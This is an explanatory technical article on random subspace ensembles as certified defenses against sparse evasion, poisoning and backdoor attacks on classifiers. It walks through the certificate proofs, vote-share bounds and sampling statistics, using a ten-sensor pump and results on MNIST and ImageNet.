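# Random subspace ensembles as certified defenses against adversarial and backdoor attacks

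## What is a random subspace ensemble, and what does it mean to certify one?

A random subspace ensemble is a classifier that decides by majority vote, with each vote based on a small random part of the input. The input has d features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table row. For each vote, a random procedure picks k of the d features, called the feature subset, and a classifier predicts a label from those k values alone. The ensemble outputs the label with the most votes. The method dates from the 1990s, when it was used to improve accuracy, and security researchers later adopted it as a defense. If an attacker can tamper with only a few features, many of the votes use no tampered values, so the attacker provably can't change the ensemble's answer when the majority is wide enough.

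### Origins of the method

*The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests* (Ho, 1998) addresses overfitting in decision trees, which classify an input through a sequence of tests on its features. A tree that fits every training example also fits chance patterns in those examples, so it does worse on new data. Pruning the tree helps but lowers its accuracy on the training examples. Ho instead grew many full trees, each on a different random selection of features. For each tree, the method sets all the other features to a constant, such as zero, both in training and when classifying a new input. The forest averages the trees' outputs, which for fully grown trees amounts to a plurality vote.

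In the main tests, each forest had 100 trees, and each tree used half of the features. The forests beat a single tree on four public datasets, though only slightly on the one with just nine features. They did better partly because their trees made different mistakes. On a DNA dataset with 180 features, two trees from the same forest agreed on about 75% of test examples, compared with 91% for trees that used all the features but resampled the training examples. Across a wider collection of datasets, Ho found that the method worked best when there were many features and some were redundant. This condition also matters for defense, because a vote based on a few features is unreliable unless those features are enough to recognize the label.

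Bryll, Gutierrez-Osuna and Quek (2003), in *Attribute bagging*, extended the idea to any learning algorithm. Their procedure searches for a good subset size, then draws random subsets of that size, and can keep only the most accurate ones for the vote. They tested it on 20 hand poses described by 28 measurements. An ensemble of 25 trees with 13 measurements each reached 97.2% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for one tree with all 28. Accuracy changed little between 8 and 18 measurements per tree. Below that range the individual trees were too crude, and above it they were too alike for voting to help much. Random forests, now a standard technique, are closely related to these methods, and Breiman discusses Ho's work among their forerunners in *Random Forests*.

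Ho observed that a tree gives the same answer to two inputs that differ only in features it does not use. Ho gave this as a reason why the trees generalize in different ways, and neither Ho nor Bryll and colleagues had an attacker in mind. But the later defenses rely on the same property, because it means that tampering with a feature cannot affect the vote of a classifier that does not use it.

In a random subspace ensemble, a "subspace" is a subset of the original coordinates. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, use the word in its more common linear algebra sense. They project each input onto the directions in which the training data vary most. Each projected coordinate is generally a weighted sum of all the features, so changing a single pixel can shift every projected coordinate. Their method also has guarantees,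 but these don't come from counting unaffected votes.

### Three attacks on a table of ten sensors

Suppose a factory monitors a pump with ten sensors. Every hour, the factory records their readings as a row in a table, and an engineer later labels the row "normal" or "faulty". A classifier trained on the old rows labels each new one. An attacker controls one or two of the sensors and can make them report anything.

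In an evasion attack, the attacker tampers only with the new row and leaves the training data clean. For example, the attacker might lower a failing pump's vibration reading so that the classifier labels the pump "normal".

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers only with the training data. For example, the vibration sensor reports false values for months, the classifier learns a false pattern from them, and it later mislabels a row whose readings are all genuine.

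A backdoor attack combines the two. The attacker plants a trigger, an odd vibration reading of, say, exactly 7.77, in old rows labeled "normal". The classifier learns to associate that value with a healthy pump and otherwise works as it should, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. When the pump later fails, the attacker makes the sensor report 7.77 so that the classifier will label the pump "normal".

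These definitions follow *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023), but usage varies. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists backdoors as one kind of poisoning, and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) also refers to "backdoor poisoning". The narrower usage of "poisoning", which excludes backdoors, is useful for certification because a proof that covers changes to the training data does not necessarily cover a trigger in the test input.

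All three attacks on the pump are sparse, or L0, attacks. The L0 count, written r, is the number of features the attacker changes, and the attacker can change each of them by any amount. Other threat models instead allow a small change to every feature at once. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that the L0 count suits tables because columns come in different units, and no single measure of size fits both a pressure and a temperature. It also suits sensors, because whoever controls a sensor can usually make it report any number.

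What counts as one feature is partly a matter of convention. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, count a color pixel once even if all three of its channels change, while some other work counts each channel separately. The choice of what to count matters more for training data. An attacker who controls one sensor can corrupt its reading in every row, so that 100% of the training examples contain a false value. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that defenses that count corrupted examples typically tolerate fewer than 1%. Their own method counts corrupted columns instead, so the same attack has r = 1.

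### One classifier or many

Security papers apply the name "random subspace" to two different designs.

The masked-input ensemble has a single classifier. To label a new row, it makes many copies of the row, hides all but k readings in each, and runs the classifier on every copy. Levine and Feizi call this randomized ablation. They train the classifier on images with hidden pixels so that it can handle such inputs, and they encode a hidden pixel differently from a black one. For the pump, a hidden reading would be left blank, since zero may be a genuine reading. Wang and Jia (2026) call the same design the "random subspace method" in *EnsembleSHAP* and credit it to Ho and to Bryll and colleagues.

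The two older papers instead describe the separately trained ensemble, which consists of T classifiers. Each classifier has its own fixed subset of features and uses only that subset in both training and prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd use a version in which the subsets do not overlap, so every sensor feeds exactly one classifier.

Against evasion, both designs work in much the same way: a false reading in the new row can affect only the votes that use it. Against a backdoor they part company. The single classifier of a masked-input ensemble learns from the whole table. Hiding readings during training does not keep a corrupted column out, because that column is visible in some of the training copies, and whatever the classifier learns from it may influence every later vote. A proof that starts from a fixed, trained classifier has nothing to say about this. In a separately trained ensemble,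 a classifier that never reads the vibration column comes out the same whether or not the column is corrupt. (The labels are another matter, since all T classifiers learn from them.)

The choice of design determines what one can prove about backdoors. The usual masked-input guarantee is a test-time certificate, which treats the trained model as fixed and covers only changes to the new input. Separate training makes possible a joint certificate, which covers simultaneous changes to the training data and the test input. Wang and Jia list certified defenses against both adversarial and backdoor attacks among the uses of the random subspace method, so one cannot tell from the name alone which of the two a given system provides.

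### Feature subsets as an unproven defense

Researchers suspected that voting over feature subsets might resist attack before there were proofs. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) reviews a decade of this work. Biggio and colleagues found that random subspace ensembles were harder to evade than single classifiers, especially when a few features carried most of the information. Averaging over many subsets spreads the weight across more features, so an attacker trying to disguise a spam message, for example, must change more of it. Other researchers added secrecy by training classifiers on different feature subsets and choosing at random which one would answer, hoping to confuse anyone who probed the system.

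Sethi and colleagues then attacked such ensembles. Their attacker knew nothing about the model and could only submit inputs and observe whether the system accepted or rejected them. The attacker first explored the input space with probes, then generated new inputs from the probes that the system had accepted. The targets were ensembles of 50 linear classifiers, each using half of the features, on five datasets that included phishing pages and mouse movements recorded to tell people from bots. The ensembles accepted between 93% and nearly 100% of the attack inputs. A single linear classifier did about as well as the ensemble, with an average difference of one percentage point.

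A more careful attacker trained its own random subspace ensemble on the answers to its probes and kept only the probes on which that ensemble's members strongly agreed. The resulting attack inputs imitated legitimate ones across many features at once, which made them harder to detect afterwards. Randomizing the defender's answers cut the attack's success rate by 22.9% on average. But when the attacker sent each probe five times and discarded those with inconsistent answers, the success rate was within about 5% of the rate against the defender's ensemble without randomization.

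Feature subsets may still protect against some attackers. The attacker in these experiments could change every feature and needed only an input that the system accepted, whereas the earlier, more favorable findings concerned attackers who wanted to alter a given input as little as possible. But the experiments do undermine the hope that voting or secrecy provides general security. A claim of protection needs an explicit limit on the attacker, and it should hold even if the attacker knows the whole system.

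Testing against known attacks cannot establish such a claim, since a later attack may be better. For example, Pfrommer and colleagues mention a defense against sparse attacks that reduced each image to its strongest frequency components and worked until other researchers designed attacks specifically against it. Levine and Feizi say that randomly dropping pixels also began as a practical defense without a proof, and their main contribution was to supply one.

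### Certificates and how to measure them

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit changes a given prediction. The certified radius of a prediction is the largest limit r for which the certificate holds.

Suppose we divide the pump's ten sensors among five separately trained classifiers, two sensors to each, and all five vote "faulty" on a new row. Each sensor feeds only one classifier, so an attacker who controls two sensors can change at most two votes, which still leaves a 3 to 2 majority for "faulty". A third sensor could change the majority, so the certified radius is 2. If the original vote had been 4 to 1, the radius would be 1, and at 3 to 2 it would be 0. Each prediction therefore has its own radius, which may differ from row to row.

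A certificate is a lower bound on the size of a successful attack, and it doesn't establish whether such an attack exists beyond the certified radius. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified the median image against 8 changed pixels, while their attack on a sample of the images needed a median of 31. The true limit for a typical image probably lies between these figures.

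A certificate does not imply that the prediction is correct. An ensemble that labels every row "normal" is perfectly robust but useless. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is close to ordinary accuracy, and it cannot increase as r grows.

The median certified radius summarizes the curve as the largest r at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. Levine and Feizi illustrate it with five inputs. The classifier gets two of them wrong, and the other three have radii of 1, 2 and 3. Certified accuracy is 60% at r = 1 and 40% at r = 2, so the median is 1. Errors count as worse than any radius, which makes the measure sensitive to plain accuracy. Over the three correct inputs alone, the median would be 2. In one of their tests on ImageNet, a large collection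 of photographs with 1,000 classes, the median was 16 pixels over all images but 33 over the 61% that the ensemble classified correctly.

Certificates also differ in how surely they hold. To count the votes exactly, a masked-input ensemble for MNIST would have to run its classifier on every possible subset of, for instance, 45 of the 784 pixels, which is far too many. Levine and Feizi instead draw 1,000 random subsets to find the leading label and another 10,000 to estimate its share of the vote. The sample could overstate that share by chance, so their guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses the failure rate α (0.05 in most of their experiments). At that setting, up to 50 of every 1,000 certificates could be wrong on average. This risk comes from the sampling, not the attacker's skill, and drawing more subsets can reduce it.

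Hammoudeh and Lowd avoid the problem because their ensembles generally have fewer than 200 classifiers. They count every vote, so the guarantee holds with certainty under their assumed threat model. This difference comes more from the ensemble's size than from its design. With ten sensors and k = 5, for example, there are only 252 feature subsets, so a masked-input ensemble could run them all.

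## Why can changing a few features move only a limited share of the votes?

In a masked-input ensemble for the ten-sensor pump with k = 2, each vote is based on two sensor readings. There are 45 possible pairs of sensors, so the ensemble collects 45 votes. The vibration sensor belongs to nine of those pairs, so an attacker who falsifies its reading can change at most nine votes. The other 36 stay the same because the classifier receives the same two readings as before. Levine and Feizi proved a general theorem of this kind for any number of features and any classifier. The proof is short and uses only counting and elementary probability.

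### From untouched subsets to a bound on the votes

Let x be an input with d features, and let f be the base classifier, the trained model that casts the votes. For each vote, the ensemble draws a subset T of k features uniformly at random, replaces all features of x outside T with a "missing" symbol, and runs f on the result. The vote share p_y(x) is the fraction of all size-k subsets for which f outputs the label y.

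An attacker changes a set S of r features, turning x into x′. If a subset T contains none of the features in S, x and x′ agree on every feature in T. Masking the features outside T makes the two inputs identical, so f gives both the same label, however large or clever the changes were.

A subset that avoids S draws all k of its members from the d − r unchanged features. If C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k items from n, there are C(d − r, k) such subsets out of C(d, k) in total. All the others contain at least one changed feature. Their share is the affected share:

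Δ(r) = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

To get from subsets to votes, split the share of label y before the attack into two parts. Let a be the share of subsets that avoid S and yield y, and let b be the share that touch S and yield y. The attack leaves a alone but may turn b into some other value b′. So p_y(x) = a + b and p_y(x′) = a + b′, and the change in the vote share is b′ − b. The subsets that touch S make up a share Δ(r) of the total, so b and b′ both lie between 0 and Δ(r). Their difference therefore cannot exceed Δ(r) in either direction:

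|p_y(x′) − p_y(x)| ≤ Δ(r) for every label y

This is Levine and Feizi's theorem. It also covers an attacker who changes fewer than r features, because Δ grows with r.

Since all subsets are equally likely, whichever r features the attacker changes, the same number of subsets contain at least one of them. One calculation therefore covers every choice of positions and every value the attacker might put there. For eight pixels in a 784-pixel image, there are more than 10^18 choices of position alone. With any method of drawing subsets of size k, the average feature appears in a share k/d of them, so if the method is uneven, some feature appears more often than that and an attacker could target it.

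### Two rules for certifying a prediction

The theorem limits how far the vote shares can move. A certificate must show that the leading label keeps the largest share, and Levine and Feizi give two conditions that ensure this.

The one-half rule looks only at the leader. If its share before the attack is p_top, then its share afterwards is at least p_top − Δ(r). The prediction is safe if

p_top − Δ(r) > 1/2

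because a label with more than half of the votes can't be beaten.

The runner-up rule compares the leader with the label in second place, whose share is p_second. The leader can lose at most Δ(r), and any other label can gain at most Δ(r), so the prediction is safe if

p_top − p_second > 2Δ(r)

The factor of two is there because a vote that switches from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap by two votes.

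With only two labels, the runner-up rule and the one-half rule are equivalent, because the runner-up holds all the remaining votes, so p_second = 1 − p_top. With more labels, the runner-up rule certifies everything the one-half rule does, and it can certify more when the votes against the leader are split among several labels.

Suppose the factory's engineer distinguishes five conditions of the pump instead of two, and the 45 votes on a new row split 27, 5, 5, 4 and 4. One false sensor can change nine votes. In the worst case, the leader drops to 18 and a runner-up rises to 14, so the prediction doesn't change. The one-half rule can't certify it, because 18 is less than half of 45. The leader would have needed 32 votes to satisfy that rule at r = 1.

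This advantage can shrink when the ensemble estimates the vote shares from a sample, as it usually must. The one-half rule needs a reliable lower limit on one label's share, while the runner-up rule also needs upper limits on the shares of all the others. These limits must all hold at once, so there are more chances for error when there are many labels. Levine and Feizi used the one-half rule in their experiments.

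### Ten sensors and 784 pixels

For the pump with k = 2, changing one sensor affects 9 of the 45 pairs, so Δ(1) = 0.20. Changing two sensors affects 17 pairs rather than 18, because one pair contains both, so Δ(2) = 0.38. Changing three affects 24 pairs, so Δ(3) = 0.53.

With the two labels "normal" and "faulty", a prediction withstands one false sensor under the one-half rule if its label has more than 70% of the votes, which means at least 32 of 45. It needs at least 40 votes to withstand two false sensors. It would need more than 103% of the votes to withstand three, so no row can have a certified radius above 2, even if all 45 votes agree.

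MNIST images of handwritten digits have d = 784 pixels, so with k = 45 each masked copy shows less than 6% of the image. If an attacker changes eight pixels, 62% of the possible masks hide all eight, and Δ(8) is about 0.38. More than 88% of the votes must therefore agree before the one-half rule can certify a prediction at r = 8. At r = 11 the requirement is 98%. At r = 12 the affected share passes one half, so even a unanimous vote is not enough. The runner-up rule has the same limit, since at r = 12 it requires a lead of more than 2Δ(12) = 1.02, and a unanimous vote gives a lead of 1.

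There is a simpler bound for rough estimates:

Δ(r) ≤ rk/d

Each feature belongs to a share k/d of the subsets, so changing r features can affect at most a share rk/d of them. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) uses the same expression as an approximation when k and r are both much smaller than d, explaining that the classifier has k chances to pick an attacked pixel. For eight changed pixels and k = 45, the bound gives 0.46, while the exact share is 0.38. The bound is higher because it counts a subset once for each changed pixel it contains. With this bound, a defender could certify a unanimous vote against changes to at most 8 pixels instead of 11.

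When two changed features land in the same subset, the attacker has used two changes on one vote. The exact formula counts that vote only once, which lowers the share of votes the attacker can be sure to move. An ensemble whose subsets never overlap doesn't get this reduction, because the attacker can put each change in a different subset. If the ten sensors are split into five separate pairs, for example, three false sensors can spoil three of the five votes, or 60%, compared with 53% when all 45 pairs vote. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, Levine and Feizi (2022) consider a version of their defense with disjoint subsets. It performs somewhat worse than the random version, but it runs much faster and its certificates hold with certainty.

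### How to choose k

The defender chooses k, and the choice pulls in two directions. The table applies the one-half rule to 784-pixel images.

| k | Share of the image visible | Votes needed at r = 4 | Votes needed at r = 8 | Largest r for a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | over 53% | over 55% | 101 |
| 20 | 2.6% | over 60% | over 69% | 26 |
| 45 | 5.7% | over 71% | over 88% | 11 |
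| 100 | 12.8% | over 92% | impossible | 5 |

A small k makes the certificate easy to satisfy if the votes are accurate, but five pixels are too few to recognize a digit reliably. At k = 5, Levine and Feizi's ensemble labeled only 32% of the test images correctly, compared with 97% at k = 45. A large k makes the votes accurate but lets the attacker influence too many of them. The best value is in between, at the point where a further gain in agreement among the votes no longer makes up for the growth in Δ. For the median certified radius on MNIST, it was 40 to 45 pixels.

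The dependence on k is easier to see in a related scheme from *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023), which selects each part of an input for noise independently, with probability p, instead of fixing the number of visible parts. If the noise hides a selected part completely, then all r changed parts are hidden with probability p^r, and the affected share is 1 − p^r. If p leaves 45 of 784 pixels visible on average, the affected share at r = 8 is again about 0.38, with the same ceiling of 11. Since p is 1 − k/d, p^r falls to one half when r is roughly 0.7 × d/k, so halving k about doubles the ceiling. The ceiling depends almost entirely on k/d, the fraction of the input used for each vote.

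In practice, the ceiling can be what limits the certified radius. Levine and Feizi used ImageNet photographs with 50,176 pixels each. With k = 1,000, the ceiling is 34 pixels, just above the median certified radius of 33 for correctly classified photographs. A better base classifier could hardly have raised that median, though it could have classified more of the photographs correctly. A smaller k would have been needed to certify more pixels for the typical correct prediction.

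### The proof needs nothing from the base classifier

The derivation assumes only that f always gives the same label for the same input. It does not depend on how f works, how accurate it is or how it reacts to a false value. Wang and Jia note that the method needs only black-box access, meaning submitting inputs and reading off labels, so it applies to many kinds of model, including an off-the-shelf text classifier. The bound holds even if the attacker knows everything about f, because it already allows for every touched vote going wrong. But f must be the same function before and after the attack, so the certificate covers only test-time attacks.

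Because the certificate assumes so little, it has to hold for the worst possible classifier. Take the pump with k = 2 and two false sensors, which touch 17 of the 45 votes, and suppose that 39 votes are for "faulty" before the attack. Given only the vote shares, all 17 touched votes could switch from "faulty" to "normal". The count would then be 22 to 23, and the prediction would flip. With 40 votes for "faulty", the worst outcome is 23 to 22, and the prediction stays the same. So 40 is the smallest number of votes that guarantees the prediction when the defender knows only the vote count.

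Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove this in general in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*. They sort the masked inputs into those that can arise only from the clean input, those that can arise only from the attacked input, and those that can arise from both. The worst-case base classifier gives the leading label to the first group and the runner-up label to the second, so the attack lowers the leading label's vote share by exactly Δ(r) and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. They also show that, under mild conditions, for any attack larger than the certified radius, some base classifier consistent with the known limits on the vote shares makes the leading label lose or tie. A larger guarantee for the same ensemble therefore requires some knowledge of f, which they suggest as a direction for future work.

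Real classifiers are unlikely to reach this worst case. A network given 44 genuine pixels and one false one will often keep its vote, and an attacker would have to find a single set of changes that flips nearly every vote whose input includes a changed pixel. This is one reason the attack on MNIST needed many more pixels than the certificate covers.

### Why the classifier trains on masked inputs anyway

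The certificate is valid for any f, but it is useless if f's votes scatter, because the leading class's share is then low and the certified radius is zero or doesn't exist. An ordinary image classifier was not trained on images with 94% of their pixels missing, so there is little reason to expect its votes on them to agree. Levine and Feizi therefore trained f on masked images, with the same k as at test time. To save computing time, they hid the same pixels in all the images of a training batch.

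Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that this kind of training generally rules out models built from decision trees, which often do best on tabular data. In their comparison on such data, the masked-input ensemble had to use linear models instead. Random masks also don't prevent overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi's network with k = 75 correctly labeled 99% of masked training images but only 74% of masked test images. This surprised them, because the network had probably never seen the same mask twice. A larger network narrowed the gap slightly.

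The input also has to show which pixels are missing. If the ensemble painted hidden pixels black, f could not distinguish them from visible pixels without ink on MNIST, where most of the background is black. The proof would still hold, but the votes would be less accurate.

Levine and Feizi compare their masking method with one by Lee and colleagues, which keeps each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a random one, so the classifier can't tell which values are genuine. Their calculation uses ImageNet-sized inputs and counts each color channel as a separate feature. To certify a prediction against a change to one feature when 59.6% of the votes are correct, random replacement can keep 10% of the values on average, and masking can keep 9.6%. But the masked copy carries about 116,000 bits of information about the original, compared with about 51,000 for the randomized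 copy. These figures illustrate how much more information random replacement loses, though they assume that all images are equally likely, which Levine and Feizi acknowledge is false for photographs.

Levine and Feizi doubled the number of channels to encode the missing symbol. A grayscale pixel with brightness s between 0 and 1 becomes the pair (s, 1 − s), so black is (0, 1) and white is (1, 0). A missing pixel is (0, 0). The two numbers add up to 1 for every real shade and to 0 for a missing pixel, so the missing symbol is distinct and no closer to one shade than to another. Color images get six channels in the same way. Words have no brightness to invert, so *RS-Del* (2023), which adapts the method to sequences, adds a null value to the list of possible symbols.

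The exact encoding of hidden pixels matters little. When Levine and Feizi filled them with the average pixel value of the training set, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The median radius fell from 8 to 7 on MNIST and stayed at 7 on CIFAR-10. Few real pixels have the average's shade of gray, so the network could still identify most of the hidden pixels.

The filler must not depend on the input. If each hidden sensor reading were replaced with the average of the other nine, for example, a false vibration reading would shift the filler in every masked copy, including the copies that hide the vibration sensor. Those copies would no longer be identical before and after the attack, and the first step of the proof would fail.

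## How is the bound computed from a finite number of votes, and can it be made larger?

Both certification rules need the exact vote shares. The factory can count all 45 votes on the pump. But an MNIST image with k = 45 has about 4 × 10^73 possible masks, according to *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, so the defender has to estimate the leading label's share from a random sample.

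### A lower limit from a random sample

Levine and Feizi took their sampling procedure from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, who had developed it for a defense that adds random noise to every pixel. For masks it works as follows:

1. Draw N₀ feature subsets at random, run the base classifier on the masked copies, and call the most frequent label y.
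2. Draw N new subsets and count the votes for y.
3. From this count, compute a lower limit on y's true vote share. The method must give a limit that is too high with probability at most α.
4. If the lower limit is one half or less, abstain, which means issuing no certificate.
5. Otherwise, return y and the largest r for which the lower limit minus Δ(r) is above one half.

The procedure needs two samples because, when the vote is close, the label with the most votes in a sample often leads by chance. A limit computed from the same votes would tend to overstate its share. If the first sample gives the wrong label, the procedure usually abstains, because that label's true share is at most one half and its limit in step 3 is unlikely to be above one half. The first sample can therefore be small. Cohen and colleagues used 100 votes for it and 100,000 for the second.

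Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a 1934 method for yes-or-no counts. If x of the N votes are for y, the lower limit is the value of the true share p at which the probability of getting x or more votes for y equals α. If the true share were any smaller, this probability would be below α.

The calculation is simplest when all N votes agree. A label with true share p wins all N votes with probability p^N, and setting this equal to α gives a lower limit of α^(1/N). The limit is 0.933 with N = 100 and α = 0.001, and 0.9997 with N = 10,000 and α = 0.05. It is below 1 for any finite N, so sampling cannot prove that the share is 1, even if every possible mask yields the same label.

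The next table shows what sampling costs on MNIST with k = 45, α = 0.05 and the one-half rule.

| Votes drawn | Lower limit if 90% are for y | Certified radius | Lower limit if all are for y | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.836 | 6 | 0.970 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.883 | 8 | 0.997 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.895 | 8 | 0.9997 | 11 |
| all masks | 0.900 | 8 | 1 | 11 |

In both cases 1,000 votes are enough, because the radius is a whole number of pixels and a slightly higher limit rarely adds another one. When Levine and Feizi repeated their MNIST and ImageNet certifications with 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, the median radii did not change. Sample size matters more for the defense of Cohen and colleagues, because its radius goes to infinity as the vote share approaches 1, while the radius with masks has a maximum that does not depend on the number of votes.

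### What the confidence level covers

The failure rate α applies to each input separately and is taken over the random choice of masks. Once the masks are drawn, the certificate is either true or false. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, stresses that a confidence interval guarantees nothing about an individual result after the fact.

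α limits the expected share of all inputs that receive a false certificate, not the share of certificates that are false. Suppose α = 0.05 and none of 1,000 inputs is robust at some radius. On average, up to 50 of them could still receive certificates, all of them false. Real error rates are probably much lower, because the risk comes close to α only when the true vote share is just below the required value. Voráček calculates that with 1,000 votes, the chance of estimating a true vote share of 0.5 as below 0.4 is about two in a billion.

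False certificates can also inflate the certified accuracy of a whole test set. Cohen and colleagues give a correction that turns the observed accuracy into a lower limit on the true accuracy. With α = 0.001, 500 test images and 99.9% confidence in the result, the correction subtracts about one percentage point. It is larger at α = 0.05, where an observed certified accuracy of 50% on 10,000 images would fall to about 46.5%.

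A defender who wants every certificate in a batch to be true can divide α by the number of inputs. To keep the risk of any false certificate to at most 5% over 10,000 images, each image gets α = 0.000005. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the lower limit is 0.9988, and the radius on MNIST is still 11. A very small α requires few extra votes because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

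Drawing more votes and testing again whenever the limit falls just short is not valid, however, because each new test adds its own chance of error. Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which are limits that hold at every stage of sampling at once. One version tests only when the number of votes has doubled and allows the j-th test a failure rate of α/(j(j+1)), so the rates never add up to more than α, however long sampling continues. A second version needed an average of 531 votes to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image was robust at a given radius, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method and a fixed 100,000 for the usual procedure. These experiments used random noise instead of masks, but the statistical problem is the same.

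Voráček also shows that the Clopper–Pearson limit is more conservative than necessary. A sample of N votes has only N + 1 possible counts, so the limit's error rate can't equal α for every true share. With N = 100 and α = 0.001, the error rate is zero for true shares above 0.93. Randomizing the limit makes the error rate exactly α and gives better certificates, mainly for near-unanimous votes. For masks the benefit is likely to be small, again because the radius changes only by whole features.

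### The prediction is an estimate too

The certificate concerns the label that would win if every mask voted. The deployed system can't compute that label exactly either, so it draws a further sample of masks for each prediction. Cohen and colleagues' procedure compares the two most frequent labels and abstains if an even split between them could plausibly have produced the gap. With 100 votes, only two labels and α = 0.001, the leading label needs at least 67 votes to avoid an abstention.

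An attack within the certified radius cannot reduce the leading label's share of the votes below half, but it may reduce it to just above half, where the system will often abstain. Cohen and colleagues point this out and suggest certifying a margin above one half if abstentions are a concern. When Levine and Feizi attacked their own MNIST classifier, they counted an abstention as a success for the attacker, and the images they found lay on the boundary between two labels. In the factory, the engineer would have to treat an abstention as a possible fault.

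### Could the same votes prove a larger radius?

Better sampling can recover, at most, the radius that the exact vote shares would give. Jia and colleagues asked whether the exact shares could support a larger radius. Their proof, described earlier, sorts the masked inputs into three regions, according to whether they can arise from the clean input only, the attacked input only, or both. For the pump with k = 2 and two false sensors, the shared region contains 28 masked inputs and the other two contain 17 each. In general, the shared region contains C(d − r, k) masked inputs, and each of the other two contains C(d, k) − C(d − r, k).

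The proof then uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two sources of data apart. Among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, the best one flags the outcomes that are most likely under one source relative to the other. The worst possible base classifier therefore puts its votes for the leading label y in the clean-only region first, because the attack removes all of those votes. Once that region is full, the remaining votes for y must come from the shared region, where nothing changes. Similarly, a rival label gains most if all its clean votes are in the shared region and it also receives every vote in the attacked-only region.

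For a single predicted label, this gives the same limits that Levine and Feizi had already found by counting. Jia and colleagues also tighten the limits by rounding. A vote share is a whole number of subsets divided by C(d, k), so the defender can round a lower limit up to the next multiple of 1/C(d, k) and round upper limits down. Suppose a sample of the pump's votes puts the share of "faulty" at 0.69 or more, and certifying r = 1 requires more than 0.70. Since 0.69 of 45 votes is 31.05, the true number must be at least 32, a share of about 0.71, which is enough. On MNIST, with 4 × 10^73 masks, rounding changes the limits too little to matter. It helps only when there are few subsets, and in that case the defender could run them all instead of sampling.

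The lemma is more useful when a system returns several labels, as a search engine or recommender does. Let the ensemble return the m labels with the most votes. Label y is certain to stay among them if

p_y − Δ(r) > min over t = 1, …, m of (S_t + Δ(r)) / t

where S_t is the sum of the t smallest shares among y's m strongest rivals. With m = 1, this is the runner-up rule. With larger m, the attacker has to lift m rivals to y's level, and the rivals must divide the votes the attacker controls. The weakest of any t rivals can't have more than their average, which is where the division by t comes from.

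Suppose the votes on the pump's five possible conditions split 31, 4, 4, 3 and 3, and two sensors are false, which can change up to 17 votes. The leader may fall to 14 votes while one rival rises to 21, so the rule can't certify it as the top label. But pushing it out of the top two would require two rivals to reach at least 14 votes each. The two strongest start with 8 votes between them and can gain 17 more, for an average of 12.5, so they can't both reach 14 and the leader stays in the top two. Treating each rival separately wouldn't establish this, because it would count all 17 votes for both of them.

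### What the tightness theorem rules out

The tightness theorem of Jia and colleagues shows that limits on the vote shares alone cannot certify a larger radius, because some base classifier that fits those limits would make the leading label lose or tie. The theorem requires only that the limits be compatible with shares that add up to 1 and that enough features remain unchanged. For m > 1, the proof leaves a gap of one feature, because the attacker's votes come in whole masks and may not divide among the rival labels in exactly the right proportions.

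That base classifier may be tailored to the attack, so the one the defender actually trained may withstand larger attacks. Hammoudeh and Lowd say that Levine and Feizi's guarantees are often loose in practice, especially for larger attacks.

The theorem also applies only to this kind of ensemble and to a plain count of its votes. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) compares Box-NN, a classifier of a different design, with the masked-input ensemble. The paper also notes that Hammoudeh and Lowd obtain a better certificate by combining votes with a more complicated rule than majority.

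### Where the reported gains come from

In their headline result, Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 69.2% on ImageNet with five changed pixels and three predicted labels, compared with 9.0% for an earlier method. The earlier method adds noise to every pixel, and its guarantee limits the overall size of a change, so they had to convert that guarantee into a number of pixels. The gap mostly reflects the advantage of masking over noise against attacks that change a few pixels.

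The comparison with Levine and Feizi on a single predicted label is more informative. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rises from 70.4% to 74.6% for one changed pixel and from 61.0% to 63.6% for five. On ImageNet it rises from 60.2% to 63.4% and from 58.6% to 60.8%. These gains come entirely from how the vote shares are estimated, not from the new theorem. Jia and colleagues report that the two formulas for the radius give nearly identical results, so they used their own for both methods.

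Levine and Feizi used the one-half rule, which in effect assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival. Cohen and colleagues had defended this shortcut because, in their experience, most of the remaining votes do go to one runner-up. Jia and colleagues instead use SimuEM, which computes a lower limit for the leader and a separate upper limit for every other label. With c labels, each limit fails with probability at most α/c, so all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − α.

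The separate limits make the runner-up rule usable, and they stay tight when the sample is large. With 1,000 labels, α = 0.001 and 100,000 votes, a label that receives no votes has an upper limit of about 0.00014. The gains are still modest, at 7 to 21 more certified images out of 500, depending on the number of changed pixels.

### Assuming a weaker attacker

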